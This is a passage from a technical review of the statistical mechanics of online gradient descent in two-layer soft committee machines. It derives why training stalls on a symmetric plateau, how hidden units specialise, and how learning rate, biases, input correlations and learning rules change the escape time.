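−(2Kη/π) [(2K − 1)/(2K + 1)]^(3/2) and −(4Kη/π) [(2K − 1)/(2K + 1)]^(1/2).

The first governs the common length of the student vectors along the diagonal. For K = 3 and η = 0.1, a deviation in this length shrinks by a factor of e as α increases by about 9. The second governs a perpendicular component shared by all the vectors. The squared length of this component shrinks by the same factor as α increases by about 3. Both times are short compared with the plateau in the standard run.

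The error can fall if the student vectors turn in different directions. For K = 2, the error is 0.0116 when all four entries of R are 0.408. If both student vectors turn towards B_1, so that each has overlaps of 0.508 with B_1 and 0.308 with B_2, the error rises to 0.0298. If J_1 instead turns towards B_1 and J_2 towards B_2 by the same amount, the error falls to 0.0104, because the student has begun to distinguish inputs whose activations have the same sum. Its output is now 1.52 for the activations (3, 0) and still 1.56 for (1.5, 1.5).

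In this second kind of turn, the changes in the student vectors add up to zero, and to second order the terms from Q and from the vectors' lengths cancel. The changes in each row of R also add up to zero, so they have no first-order effect. This leaves only the second-order effect of R, which is negative because the arcsine curves upwards for positive arguments and enters the error with a minus sign. The symmetric fixed point is therefore a saddle of the full error for every K = M above one, and the error falls in a direction that leads towards specialisation.

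The review *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* describes the fixed point behind the plateau as strongly attractive in almost all directions and weakly repulsive in one, which explains how a student can come so close to an unstable state. The review also counts at least ten fixed points for a simple two-layer network at η = 1, so the symmetric one is not the only one where the overlaps can stay constant.

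### What a finite learning rate adds

At η = 0.1, the measured values differ slightly from the small-η theory. Saad and Solla found that in the standard run the overlaps between different student vectors agreed with the predicted 0.2, but the squared lengths were larger. They wrote Q = Q* + Δ, where the excess Δ is the squared length of the perpendicular component J_i^⊥, which the η² term in the equation for Q maintains. The student vectors on the plateau are therefore no longer identical, because they share only the component along the diagonal.

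Assuming that R and C keep their fixed-point values, Saad and Solla expanded the error to first order in Δ:

ε_g = (K/π) { π/6 − K arcsin [1/(2K)] + √((2K − 1)/(2K + 1)) Δ }.

For K = 3 the last term is 0.81Δ. An excess of only 0.005 therefore lifts the plateau from 0.0203 to 0.0243, a fifth higher. Saad and Solla observed that Δ increases with η, so a larger learning rate means a higher plateau. (Their text has the plateau rising with decreasing η, which contradicts their own formula and must be a slip.)

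The formula depends on the perpendicular components of different units being uncorrelated. Without that assumption, the lowest-order increase in the error is

(1/π) √((2K − 1)/(2K + 1)) · |J_1^⊥ + … + J_K^⊥|².

On the plateau, all the units have nearly the same slope, so small changes in their vectors add up in the output and the error depends on the sum of the components. For K uncorrelated components, each of squared length Δ, the squared length of their sum is KΔ, which gives Saad and Solla's term. But if the components cancel, then to this order they do not affect the error and gradient descent does not remove them.

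In West's calculation, the same fact appears as an eigenvalue of exactly zero at small η, for a change in which Q grows while C shrinks. At the next order in η, this eigenvalue becomes positive. The state with Q = C is then unstable even within the symmetric subspace, and the student vectors move apart in directions outside the teacher's space until they reach another fixed point with Q above C. The hidden units do not specialise during this change, since all the entries of R remain equal. West could not find the second fixed point analytically, but computed it numerically for K = 5 over a range of learning rates. As η increased, R hardly changed, Q rose and C fell. The values diverged near a critical learning rate.

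The fall in C means that the perpendicular components are negatively correlated and partly cancel, so for a given excess length the plateau should rise less than Saad and Solla's formula predicts. Their assumption looks adequate at η = 0.1, where they saw no change in C, but becomes doubtful at larger learning rates.

Noise on the labels has a similar effect to a larger learning rate, because it makes the corrections more erratic. In *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla added Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the teacher's output. This widened the gap between Q and C on the plateau, and for weak noise the error there rose in proportion to ησ².

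The plateau can occur without all the entries of R being equal, because that equality requires a teacher whose units are interchangeable. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) replaced the independent inputs with correlated ones, whose variance falls off as a power law from one direction to the next. With four hidden units in each network, the student-teacher overlaps settled at four different values instead of one, while the overlaps between student units still shared a single value, apart from small deviations.

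## What breaks the symmetry between the hidden units?

Saad and Solla explain that the random starting weights break the symmetry by making the hidden units slightly different. Near the fixed point, these differences grow exponentially, at a rate that follows from the equations of motion.

### The direction of escape

Number the student's hidden units so that unit i is the one that will later match teacher unit i. Near the fixed point we can then write R_ii = R* + r for the overlaps that will win and R_in = R* + s for all the others. The squared lengths Q and the overlaps C between student vectors may deviate too, by q and c. Saad and Solla linearised the small-η equations in these four deviations and found a single combination that grows:

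q = c = 0 and s = −r/(K − 1).

Each student unit's overlap with one teacher unit increases, and its overlaps with the others decrease by equal amounts that add up to that increase. For K = 3 and r = 0.02, the first overlap rises from 0.258 to 0.278, and the other two each fall from 0.258 to 0.248.

The student weight vector J_i moves towards the teacher vector B_i and away from the average of the other teacher vectors. J_i points along the cube's diagonal and this movement is perpendicular to it, so J_i turns without getting longer. West and Saad call this a pure rotation in *On-line learning with adaptive back-propagation in two-layer networks* (1997).

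The geometry also explains why Q and C stay put at first. Freeman and Saad (1997), in *The Dynamics of On-line Learning in Radial Basis Function Networks*, point out that at small η the student vectors lie in the space spanned by the teacher vectors, so R and S (the smaller overlaps) determine everything else:

Q = R² + (K − 1)S² and C = 2RS + (K − 2)S².

To first order, Q and C both change by 2R*(r + (K − 1)s), which is zero for the growing combination of r and s. Subtracting the expression for C from the one for Q gives the exact relation Q − C = (R − S)², so when R and S differ by 0.1, Q and C differ by only 0.01. In the standard run with three hidden units, the student-teacher overlaps therefore separate visibly while the student vectors still look equally correlated with one another.

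The error does not change to first order either, since the changes in each row of R cancel.

### The growth rate

With C = Q, the equation of motion for R becomes

dR_in/dα = (2η/π) · 1/(1 + Q) · { (1 + Q)/√(2(1 + Q) − R_in²) − R_in Σ_m R_im/√(2(1 + Q) − R_im²)
 − (1 + Q) Σ_j R_jn/√(1 + 2Q) + KQ R_in/√(1 + 2Q) }.

The first two terms in the braces come from the teacher's output and the last two from the student's. We now substitute R_ii = R* + r and R_in = R* + s, and keep only the terms proportional to r in the equation for R_ii.

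The third term contains the sum of a column of R, which does not change because r + (K − 1)s = 0. In the second term, the sum over m is likewise unchanged to first order, and only the factor R_in in front of it contributes. That leaves

dr/dα = (2η/π) · r · { R*/(2(1 + Q*) − R*²)^(3/2) + (K/(1 + Q*)) [ Q*/√(1 + 2Q*) − R*/√(2(1 + Q*) − R*²) ] }.

The square bracket is zero because R*/√(2(1 + Q*) − R*²) = Q*/√(1 + 2Q*) is one of the two conditions that define the fixed point. The two contributions proportional to K are each much larger than the remaining one, but they cancel exactly, which is why the instability is so weak.

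Inserting Q* = 1/(2K − 1) and R* = 1/√(K(2K − 1)) simplifies 2(1 + Q*) − R*² to (2K + 1)/K, and the result is

dr/dα = (η/τ) r, with τ = (π/2K)(2K − 1)^(1/2)(2K + 1)^(3/2).

Saad and Solla's time constant is π(2K + 1)√(1 − 1/(4K²)), where K is the number of hidden units. It grows almost linearly with K, from about 15.2 for two hidden units to 21.7 for three, 34.4 for five and 65.9 for ten, and approaches 2πK for large K.

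At η = 0.1 and K = 3, the deviation r grows by a factor of e each time α increases by 217, which takes 217,000 examples with a thousand inputs. A deviation in the common length of the student vectors shrinks by the same factor each time α increases by about 9. This deviation shrinks exactly (2K − 1)² times as fast as r grows, or 25 times as fast for three hidden units and 361 times for ten. A student with many hidden units therefore settles onto the plateau much faster than it leaves.

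The same constant determines how the error starts to fall. To second order,

ε_g ≈ ε_g* − K² r² / (2τ(K − 1)).

For three hidden units and r = 0.05, the larger overlap is 0.308, already a third larger than the smaller ones at 0.233. The error has only fallen from 0.0203 to 0.0200, so this change would be easy to miss by watching the error alone.

### Why the activation function has to be curved

The surviving term has a simple interpretation. Integration by parts turns the equation for R into

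dR_in/dα = η { ⟨g′(x_i) g′(y_n)⟩ − Σ_j R_jn ⟨g′(x_i) g′(x_j)⟩ + R_in ⟨g″(x_i)(ζ − σ)⟩ }.

The sum over j describes what the student's own output already accounts for. On the plateau its averages are the same for every j, so it depends only on the column sum of R, which stays constant. The last term is zero at the fixed point, where the student's errors average to zero for every value of x_i, and it remains zero to first order. Only the first term responds to a small turn of the student vectors, and its derivative with respect to R_in gives the growth rate:

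η/τ = η ⟨g″(x_i) g″(y_n)⟩.

Student unit i learns mostly from examples on which x_i is near zero, where its activation function is steep. Teacher unit n's output varies most when y_n is near zero. If x_i and y_n are slightly more correlated than average, they are both near zero more often, and unit i learns a little more of teacher unit n's contribution to the label. This further increases the correlation between x_i and y_n.

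In a linear network g″ is zero everywhere, so no such feedback exists. Specialisation would not reduce the error either, because a linear student's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, and the error is zero once that sum is right.

Curvature alone does not guarantee that each student unit will match a single teacher unit. If every hidden unit squared its activation, a teacher with two units would output y_1² + y_2², which equals ½(y_1 + y_2)² + ½(y_1 − y_2)². A student whose vectors pointed along B_1 + B_2 and B_1 − B_2 could then reproduce the teacher's output exactly without matching either teacher unit. Zhou and colleagues find in their analysis of wide networks that specialisation depends on the components of the activation function above degree two. For erf, the lowest of these is cubic.

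If curvature drives the escape, it should slow down when the hidden units are nearly linear. West and Saad confirmed this by giving all the teacher vectors a common squared length T instead of one. Converted to the output scaling used here, their growth rate is

(2Kη/π) · T² / { √(K(1 + T) − T) · [K(1 + T) + T]^(3/2) },

which reduces to η/τ for T = 1 and falls as T² for short teacher vectors. With three hidden units and T = 0.1, the time constant rises from 21.7 to about 590. West and Saad's explanation is that the symmetric state is already a very good approximation to a nearly linear teacher, so the examples contain little information about the rest.

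Teacher units that resemble one another have a similar effect. *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* treats the case K = M = 2 by following the angle λ between the two student vectors. When both teacher vectors have length one and the angle between them is κ, a small λ grows according to

dλ/dα = (4η/π) · sin²κ / { √(3 − cos κ) · (5 + cos κ)^(3/2) } · λ.

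For teacher vectors at right angles, this gives η/15.2, which independently confirms Saad and Solla's value. The time constant is 21.4 at 60 degrees and 37 at 41 degrees, where the overlap of the teacher vectors is 0.75.

Freeman and Saad found the opposite dependence on K in radial basis function networks. Each hidden unit in these networks has a centre in the input space, and its output falls off as a Gaussian function of the input's distance from that centre. For large K, the growth rate of the instability increases in proportion to K, whereas in the soft committee machine it decreases as 1/K. Simulations confirmed that wider radial basis function networks leave the plateau sooner. Freeman and Saad attribute the contrast to the shape of the units. A small shift of a localised unit changes the output drastically, while the output of S-shaped units changes gradually, and adding more S-shaped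 units smooths the error surface. Both types of network have permutation symmetry, so the symmetry alone does not explain why wide soft committee machines are slow to leave the plateau.

All these rates neglect the η² term. At larger learning rates the student settles at the fixed point with Q above C, which West and Saad studied numerically. The escape direction is still the same pure rotation, but the growth rate is no longer proportional to η. It reaches a maximum as η increases, then declines. In some cases it becomes negative, which makes the symmetric state stable, so a student near it never specialises.

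### From small differences to matched units

Exponential growth ends when r is no longer small compared with R*. The table shows what the small-η equations predict for a student with K = M = 2 from then until the end of training.

| R − S | R | S | Q | C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0116 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.0089 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0054 |
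| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.0021 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

By the time R − S reaches 0.3, S has fallen by a third and C by only a tenth. Most of the decline in C and most of the growth in Q come later. The student vectors have to lengthen because each student unit must now reproduce a whole teacher unit, whereas before it contributed only part of the average.

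Specialisation is less abrupt than the drop in a typical error curve suggests. R − S takes between four and five time constants to rise from 0.1 to 0.9, or nearly 700 units of α at η = 0.1, and its relative growth rate falls throughout. After a long plateau the rise still looks sudden, because R − S may have taken many more time constants to grow from a tiny starting value to 0.1.

This description assumes that all the student units specialise together, so that a single R and a single S describe them all. For two hidden units, *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* checked this assumption by training actual networks with a thousand inputs, starting from independent random weights. The error and the overlaps changed over training in a way that agreed well with the simplified equations.

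### Which student unit takes which teacher unit?

Writing the winning overlaps as R_ii assumes the pairing between student and teacher units in advance. To find out how the pairing comes about, let every entry of R deviate from R* by its own small amount d_in. The derivation of the growth rate used only the fact that the deviations sum to zero in each row and column, so any pattern with this property grows at the rate η/τ. There are (K − 1)² independent patterns of this kind, which means one for two hidden units, four for three, and 81 for ten.

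Since they all grow equally fast, the linear equations do not favour any pairing. They enlarge whatever pattern the random starting weights left behind and keep its proportions. For K = 2 the pattern is a single number,

d = ¼ (R_11 − R_12 − R_21 + R_22),

and its sign decides the outcome. If d is positive, student unit 1 takes teacher unit 1; if it is negative, they pair the other way round.

A student unit may not specialise to the teacher unit it was closest to. Suppose that on reaching the plateau, student unit 1 exceeds R* by 0.001 in its overlap with B_1 and by 0.002 in its overlap with B_2, while the figures for unit 2 are 0 and 0.003. Both units are closer to B_2, but this shared imbalance decays quickly because it makes the two units together reproduce too much of teacher unit 2 and too little of teacher unit 1. This leaves d = 0.0005, and unit 1 specialises to B_1 because unit 2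 has the larger imbalance towards B_2.

With three or more hidden units, the sign of one number no longer determines which student unit pairs with which teacher unit. The pairing emerges when the deviations grow so large that the linear equations no longer hold. Two effects then make one overlap dominate each row and column. First, the average ⟨g′(x_i) g′(y_n)⟩ rises more and more steeply with R_in, so the largest overlaps grow faster than the others. Second, once one student unit reproduces most of a teacher unit, less of that teacher unit's contribution remains in the error for the other student units to learn.

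### Teachers with unequal units

The hidden units specialise simultaneously when all the teacher units are equally important. Saad and Solla contrast this with a graded teacher, whose weight vectors have different lengths. There the student leaves the symmetric state in separate steps, in order of the teacher units' relevance to the task.

Unequal lengths could produce this order in two ways. A teacher unit with a longer vector contributes more to the label. For squared lengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the outputs of the three units have variances of 0.41, 0.33 and 0.22. Its activation also reaches the curved parts of erf more often, which strengthens the feedback between it and any student unit that has begun to align with it. For teachers whose three units all have the same squared length, West and Saad's formula gives time constants of 15.4, 21.7 and 46.8 at squared lengths of 1.5, 1 and 0.5.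 The rates will differ in a teacher with mixed lengths, but the gap between the longest and the shortest vector is large enough to suggest why the student specialises to the strongest unit first. The student units that have not yet specialised are then still interchangeable, and have to divide the remaining teacher units among themselves.

Unequal teacher vectors do not remove the plateau by themselves. They make some columns of R larger than others, but they do so for every student unit alike, so the student units still have to become different from one another. In a run by Freeman and Saad, a radial basis function network with three hidden units and eight inputs learned from a teacher whose vectors had squared lengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The plateau lasted from about example 4,000 to example 50,000, and during it the overlaps with the three teacher units differed only because the teacher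 vectors had different lengths. Specialisation took until about example 170,000.

Freeman and Saad then reversed the sign of one of the teacher's output weights and changed nothing else. The plateau disappeared, and the student units began to differ at once. Their output weights were trainable, so units could separate into those that add to the output and those that subtract from it. In larger networks, the units within each group are still interchangeable, and training passes through a series of shorter plateaus instead of a single long one. Trainable biases can have a similar effect in the soft committee machine, as in West and Saad's runs.

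## How long does the plateau last, and what shortens it?

A student leaves the plateau when the differences between its hidden units have grown large enough to affect the error. They grow by a factor of e each time α increases by τ/η, so a starting asymmetry r_0 reaches a final value r_f after

α_esc ≈ (τ/η) ln(r_f / r_0).

The linearised equations gave τ = 21.7 for three hidden units. We still need values for the two asymmetries.

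### An estimate for random starting weights

For random starting vectors of length one, r_0 is the size of a typical chance overlap, 1/√N. This gives

α_esc ≈ (τ/η)(½ ln N + ln r_f).

R* is a reasonable choice for r_f, because by that point the winning overlap has doubled and the error is clearly falling. With K = 3 and η = 0.1, R* is 0.258 and the time constant τ/η is 217.

| Starting asymmetry | Number of inputs that would produce it | Time constants until escape | α at escape |
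|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 450 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 1,200 |
| 10⁻¹² | 10²⁴ | 26.3 | 5,700 |

Increasing the number of inputs, N, from a thousand to a million makes the plateau less than three times as long in α. The plateau's length in examples grows much more, from about 450,000 to 1.2 billion, because one unit of α is N examples.

The last row is the setting of Saad and Solla's standard run, whose plateau is about thirteen times as long as that of a student with a thousand inputs. Saad and Solla had to put in a small starting value by hand, because in the limit of infinite N the starting overlaps are zero and a student governed by the equations never specialises. For the same reason, a limit taken at fixed α does not necessarily describe the escape from the plateau.

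Michael Biehl, Peter Riegler and Christian Wöhler published a formula with the same dependence on N in 1996. Worschech and Rosenow restate it in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* as

α_P − α_0 = τ_esc (D − ½ ln σ_J² + ½ ln N).

Here α_0 is a point early on the plateau, α_P is its end, τ_esc is the time constant with the learning rate included, and D is a constant of order one. The starting weights have variance σ_J², in units where σ_J = 1 gives student vectors of length one. Worschech and Rosenow call the derivation heuristic, and so is the estimate above. The extra term appears because shorter starting vectors have smaller overlaps. Making the starting weights a hundred times smaller prolongs the plateau by 4.6 time constants, as much as making N ten thousand times larger.

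Richert and colleagues also found that the plateau length depends on the logarithm of the variance of the starting overlaps. They presumably mean that the length falls linearly as the logarithm rises, although they describe the two as inversely proportional.

In their study of biases, West and Saad measured this dependence for K = M = 2 by solving the full equations with η = 1 (in the output scaling used here). They varied the size r̂ of the starting cosines between student and teacher vectors and recorded the α at which the error had fallen to 10⁻⁸. The results fitted α = 187.7 − 16.9 ln r̂. The coefficient of the logarithm should equal the time constant, which is 15.2 in the small-η theory. The η² term, which slows the escape at this learning rate, probably accounts for most of the difference. According to the fit, reaching this error takes α = 655 when the cosines start at 10⁻¹², and 246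 when they start at a size typical for a network with a thousand inputs.

### What the estimate leaves out

Before the student reaches the plateau, the asymmetry changes at a different rate from η/τ. This changes the effective r_0 by some factor that does not depend on N. A factor of two shifts the escape time by 0.7 time constants, or 150 units of α in the standard run. That shift is small compared with an estimate of 5,700, but it is a third of the estimate for a thousand inputs.

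The formula also uses a typical starting asymmetry, but the actual asymmetry varies from run to run. With two hidden units, a single number d determines the pairing, and its starting value is normally distributed around zero. About one run in twelve starts with d within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. Such a run stays on the plateau at least 2.3 time constants longer than one that starts a standard deviation from zero. Increasing N reduces all the starting values by the same factor, so the spread in α does not shrink.

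Training examples also add some asymmetry, because the random parts of the corrections do not cancel completely. Their total is again of order 1/√N. A student that started with d = 0 would therefore still escape, provided its vectors were not identical.

Finally, N must be large compared with K². For wide networks R* is about 0.7/K, so with ten hidden units and a thousand inputs the starting asymmetry of 0.032 is almost half of R*. The linear theory hardly applies to such a student, and little exponential growth remains.

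### More hidden units need smaller steps

At a fixed learning rate, the time constant of a wide network is about 2πK/η and grows in proportion to K. But the learning rate cannot stay fixed as K increases. One training step changes each activation on its own example by about ηδ_i, and therefore changes the student's output by about

η (ζ − σ) Σ_i g′(x_i)².

On the plateau of a wide network all the activations are small, so each squared slope is close to its maximum of 2/π. The step then removes the error on this example when η = π/(2K). At η = π/K it overshoots so far that the error is as large as before with the opposite sign, and larger steps make it worse. The learning rate must therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/K. Writing η = c/K gives

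τ/η ≈ 2πK²/c,

so the time spent on the plateau grows as K². With η = 1/K, the exact time constant is 65 for three hidden units and 659 for ten.

Even this estimate is optimistic. In their paper on adaptive back-propagation, West and Saad computed numerically which learning rate gives the fastest escape. For wide networks, this learning rate falls as K^(−5/3) in the output scaling used here, which makes the plateau grow as K^(8/3). Doubling the number of hidden units therefore makes the plateau more than six times as long. West and Saad attribute this to the student vectors being highly correlated within the teacher's space while also lengthening outside it, which makes the gap between the student's and teacher's outputs grow faster than it would for independent units. Convergence after specialisation takes a time proportional only to K, so the plateau takes up nearly all of a wide student's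 training time.

Adding units to the student alone has a milder effect. For a teacher with two units, Richert and colleagues found that the plateau lengthened in proportion to K, the number of hidden units in the student. Their output scaling divides each hidden unit's correction by K. When they rescaled the learning rate to compensate, the curves for different K coincided.

### Biases that differ from the start

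The student's initial weights are random relative to the unknown teacher, so their starting asymmetry is bound to be small. The biases have no such limit, because there are only K of them and the user can set them freely. West and Saad started the student's two biases at 0 and 0.5 in the run where teacher biases of ±0.1 removed the plateau almost entirely. When they started both at zero, the error curve was almost indistinguishable from that of a student without biases. Between these extremes, the plateau shortened linearly with the logarithm of the difference between the two biases, as expected if this difference played the role of r_0.

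Spreading the student's biases helps only if the teacher's biases differ as well. When both teacher biases were zero, the student learned fastest with both of its own at zero. A larger spread slowed it down, and above a critical spread it never specialised. Its biases then settled at large values of opposite sign, while both weight vectors still overlapped equally with both teacher vectors. The critical spread was about 0.40 for starting cosines of 10⁻¹² and, according to West and Saad's fit, is about 0.73 for a thousand inputs. This trap disappeared for teacher biases beyond ±0.17, but larger networks had more traps of the same kind. Without knowing the teacher, one therefore cannot choose starting values that are safe in every case.

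Endres and Riegler proposed training the biases and output weights faster, with steps N times larger. A first-layer step changes an activation by order one, but a bias step of order 1/N changes it by only 1/N. With two hidden units and both teacher biases equal to one, larger bias steps made the error decay significantly faster. Their curves for faster output weights show quicker convergence, but they are for a single hidden unit, which has no plateau, so they are little evidence about escape. West and Saad warn that very fast bias updates early in training can drive the biases to extreme values, which left the student in a suboptimal state in one of their tasks with three hidden units.

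### Learning rules that amplify small differences

An obvious way to break the symmetry faster is to change the slope g′(x_i), since the rest of the correction is common to all the hidden units. West and Saad replaced it with g′(βx_i), where β is above one. The student then learns mostly from examples with small activations, for which the slopes of similar units differ more. For small learning rates and a teacher with vectors of length one, the growth rate of the asymmetry is proportional to

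β / (2K + β)^(3/2),

which is largest at β = 4K. With three hidden units this choice makes the escape 2.9 times as fast, and with ten units 8.3 times. Most of the advantage disappears when one also chooses the best learning rate for each method. The plateau then grows as K^(5/2) instead of K^(8/3), a gain of only K^(1/6). A large β also slowed the final convergence in their example with three hidden units, so one would have to lower it after specialisation.

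Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient descent changes the direction of each step by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the student's output. Near the symmetric fixed point, turning two student vectors in opposite directions barely alters the output. The matrix is therefore almost zero for this change, and its inverse amplifies that part of the step.

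Magnus Rattray and Saad extended the order-parameter equations to natural gradient descent. Inoue, Park and Okada used these equations in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* to compare natural with ordinary gradient descent for K = M = 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, the plateau lengthened roughly as the inverse cube of the angle between the teacher vectors. The growth rate near the fixed point accounts for only an inverse square. Part of the difference may come from their definition of a plateau as any period when the logarithm of the error falls more slowly than a fixed rate, which can include slow learning after the escape. Under natural gradient descent, there was almost no plateau at any angle, as long as the learning rate was small relative to the starting overlap. Simulations with a thousand inputs agreed with both results.

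The method requires knowing the input distribution, involves inverting a large matrix unless one finds a shortcut, and is unstable where the matrix is singular, including at the symmetric fixed point itself. It also doesn't produce the faster updates that Endres and Riegler recommend. They checked the inverse matrix for a single hidden unit, and all of its elements were of the same order in N.

In *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, Vicente and Caticha (1997) derived a learning rule by requiring the generalisation error to fall as fast as possible on each example. They simulated it with 5,000 inputs. For K = M = 2, the plateau was far shorter than under gradient descent with η = 1.5. The rule lengthened the student vectors and made them negatively correlated, which enlarged the small differences between them. For K = 2 and M = 1, it effectively removed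 one of the two student units by α ≈ 1.

Vicente and Caticha's short-sighted rule escapes the plateau, although West and Saad expected local optimisation to fail there. Vicente and Caticha explain that as long as the student has no information that distinguishes the teacher units, the best immediate strategy is to learn with a single unit and double its output. A student that followed this strategy would never specialise, but their rule avoids it because early in training the rule is only a stationary point of the optimisation problem, not its maximum.

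Saad and Rattray instead optimised the rule over the whole course of training. Vicente and Caticha report that this worked better for K = 3 and M = 1. Their own rule depends on R and the input distribution, neither of which is available in practice, so for now it is mainly useful for showing how much gradient descent could be improved.

### Inputs with unequal variances

All the estimates so far assume independent inputs of variance one. Yoshida and Okada derived order-parameter equations for correlated inputs in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network* (2019). The equations depend on the inputs only through the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. They solved the equations for K = M = 2, varying first the mean of the eigenvalues and then their spread.

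With all eigenvalues equal to μ, a smaller μ gave a longer and lower plateau. The length grew faster than 1/μ, which is exactly the factor by which training slows down in a linear network. West and Saad's growth rate for teacher vectors of arbitrary length explains why. Multiplying the variance of the inputs by μ has the same effect as multiplying the squared lengths of the weight vectors and the learning rate by μ. For small μ, the growth rate is proportional to the learning rate and to the square of the teacher's squared length, so it falls as μ³.

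MNIST images have a mean eigenvalue of about 0.112. If all the eigenvalues were equal to this mean, the time constant for two hidden units would be about 190 times as long as for μ = 1, and the error on the plateau would be about 1/140 as large. A student could stay on such a low plateau for a very long time without anyone noticing it in a plot of the error.

Yoshida and Okada then kept the mean eigenvalue at one and set half the eigenvalues to 1 − Δλ/2 and the other half to 1 + Δλ/2. The plateau shortened as the two values moved apart. By Worschech and Rosenow's formula for the escape time in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, the growth rate is Saad and Solla's multiplied by μ_2, the mean of the squared eigenvalues, if the teacher vectors remain uncorrelated and their activations keep variance one. Directions with a large variance contribute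 more to the activations and receive larger corrections, so an asymmetry along them grows faster. In Yoshida and Okada's case μ_2 = 1 + Δλ²/4, which is at most 2, so two eigenvalues of equal multiplicity can at best halve the time constant.

A power-law spectrum has a much larger effect. Worschech and Rosenow gave the inputs L distinct eigenvalues proportional to 1/l^(1+β), for l from 1 to L, and kept the mean at one. For β = 1, μ_2 is 4.5 when L = 10 and about 40 when L = 100, and the time constant shrinks by the same factor. For many hidden units and many eigenvalues, the time constant scales as M²/(ηL). The scaling has M² instead of M because their output scaling divides the learning rate by K. In their runs with K = M = 2, η = 0.1 and 1,024 inputs, the plateau shortened as L increased and then disappeared.

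If L is comparable to N, a few directions dominate the inputs. The teacher's overlaps, weighted by the covariance, then differ between random teachers even when N is large. The height and length of the plateau vary with these overlaps.

### Is the long plateau an artefact?

Yoshida and Okada started from the observation that plateaus seldom appear in current practice, although the theory predicts them from the symmetry of the network. The theory's own assumptions may be the cause. The standard setup combines inputs of equal variance, interchangeable teacher units and almost identical starting overlaps, all of which prolong the plateau. Moderate departures from these assumptions shorten it several times over. In a task with three hidden units, West and Saad changed the teacher's biases from all 1 to 0.9, 1 and 1.1, and training became much faster. Changing the squared lengths of the teacher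 vectors from all 1 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 also helped, though less.

The objection is right about the length of the plateau, but weaker as an argument that plateaus do not occur outside the model. Yoshida and Okada trained a small ReLU network on the IRIS flower measurements a hundred times and observed plateaus, but found none when they trained a larger network on MNIST. Because the networks also differed in size, Yoshida and Okada gave both sets of inputs to the same two-unit student, with labels from a teacher network. The learning curves still differed greatly. IRIS has a mean eigenvalue of about 15.9, which tends to produce short, high plateaus, while MNIST tends to produce long, low ones. They therefore consider it debatable whether learning on MNIST has no plateau or one too low to see.

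Architecture also affects plateaus. Yoshida and Okada cite work in which using several output units made plateaus milder, and other work in which skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, removed the singularities that cause them. Neither feature fully explains when plateaus occur, because the outcome for the same network can change with the data.

Correlated inputs also slow the student after the plateau. With a power-law spectrum, Worschech and Rosenow found that the error of a specialised student fell as α^(−β/(1+β)) over a long period, instead of exponentially. For β = 1, reducing the error tenfold during this period takes a hundred times as many examples. Directions with small variance contribute little to each correction, so the student learns the teacher's weights along them last.

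## Where does training end when the student is too small, too large or trained on noisy labels?

A student with as many hidden units as its teacher ends training as a perfect copy if the labels contain no noise and the learning rate is not too large. A smaller student always has some error left. A larger student can reproduce the teacher's output exactly, but only if its extra units don't introduce errors. Noisy labels keep disturbing the weights however long training lasts.

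### The approach to perfect learning

Suppose K = M and the student has specialised. As before, R is each student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and S its overlap with each of the others. The small difference J_i − B_i between a student vector and its teacher vector then has the squared length Q − 2R + 1, and the inner product of two such differences is C − 2S. In *Two Approaches to Optimal Annealing*, Leen, Schottky and Saad give the error to first order in these quantities:

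ε_g ≈ (K/π) { (Q − 2R + 1)/√3 + ½(K − 1)(C − 2S) }.

Saad and Solla linearised the equations of motion around R = Q = 1 and S = C = 0. They found four eigenvalues, only two of which control the final convergence.

One of them, λ_2, belongs to deviations within the space of the teacher vectors. For K = 3 it is about −0.044η. In this slow mode, R is slightly below 1, and S is above 0 by about a quarter of that shortfall. The two deviations partly cancel in the output, because the other student units supply some of what unit i lacks. The error depends on the square of these deviations, so it decays at twice the rate, 0.087η. At η = 0.1, the error shrinks by a factor of e each time α increases by about 115.

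The other eigenvalue, λ_1, belongs to the components perpendicular to the teacher vectors. The slowest to disappear are those that add up to zero across the hidden units, which also persisted on the plateau at small η. After specialisation the slopes differ from unit to unit, so these components no longer cancel on every example, and their squared lengths shrink at the rate (4/√3 − 2)η/π ≈ 0.098η for small η. This part of the error is proportional to the squared lengths, so it also decays at the rate |λ_1|.

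The slower of the two decays determines how fast the error eventually falls. Saad and Solla therefore placed the fastest convergence where λ_1 = 2λ_2. In the linearised equations for K = 3, this occurs at η ≈ 0.92, where the error decays at a rate of 0.080. But |λ_1| still increases with η there. It peaks at about 0.096 near η = 1.29, where 2|λ_2| is larger, so the best learning rate is somewhat higher than their condition implies.

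Beyond the peak, the η² term in the equation for Q slows convergence and finally prevents it. We can estimate the limit by assuming that the perpendicular components of different units are uncorrelated and all have the same squared length Δ. The linear terms then reduce Δ at the rate 4ηΔ/(√3π). The quadratic term increases it, because every unit's correction contains the output error of the whole network. Its contribution is

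(4η²/π²) { (K − 1)/3 + 1/√5 } Δ.

The two balance at

η_max = √3π / (K − 1 + 3/√5),

which is the formula that Goldt and colleagues give. Saad and Solla's original version, to first order in 1/K, is

η_max = (π/K) · (75 − 42√3)/(25√3 − 42).

The fraction equals √3 exactly, so the formula simplifies to √3π/K, or about 5.4/K. For three hidden units the two versions give 1.63 and 1.81, and for ten they give 0.53 and 0.54. At larger learning rates perfect learning is unstable, so the student cannot settle there even without noise.

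### Too few hidden units

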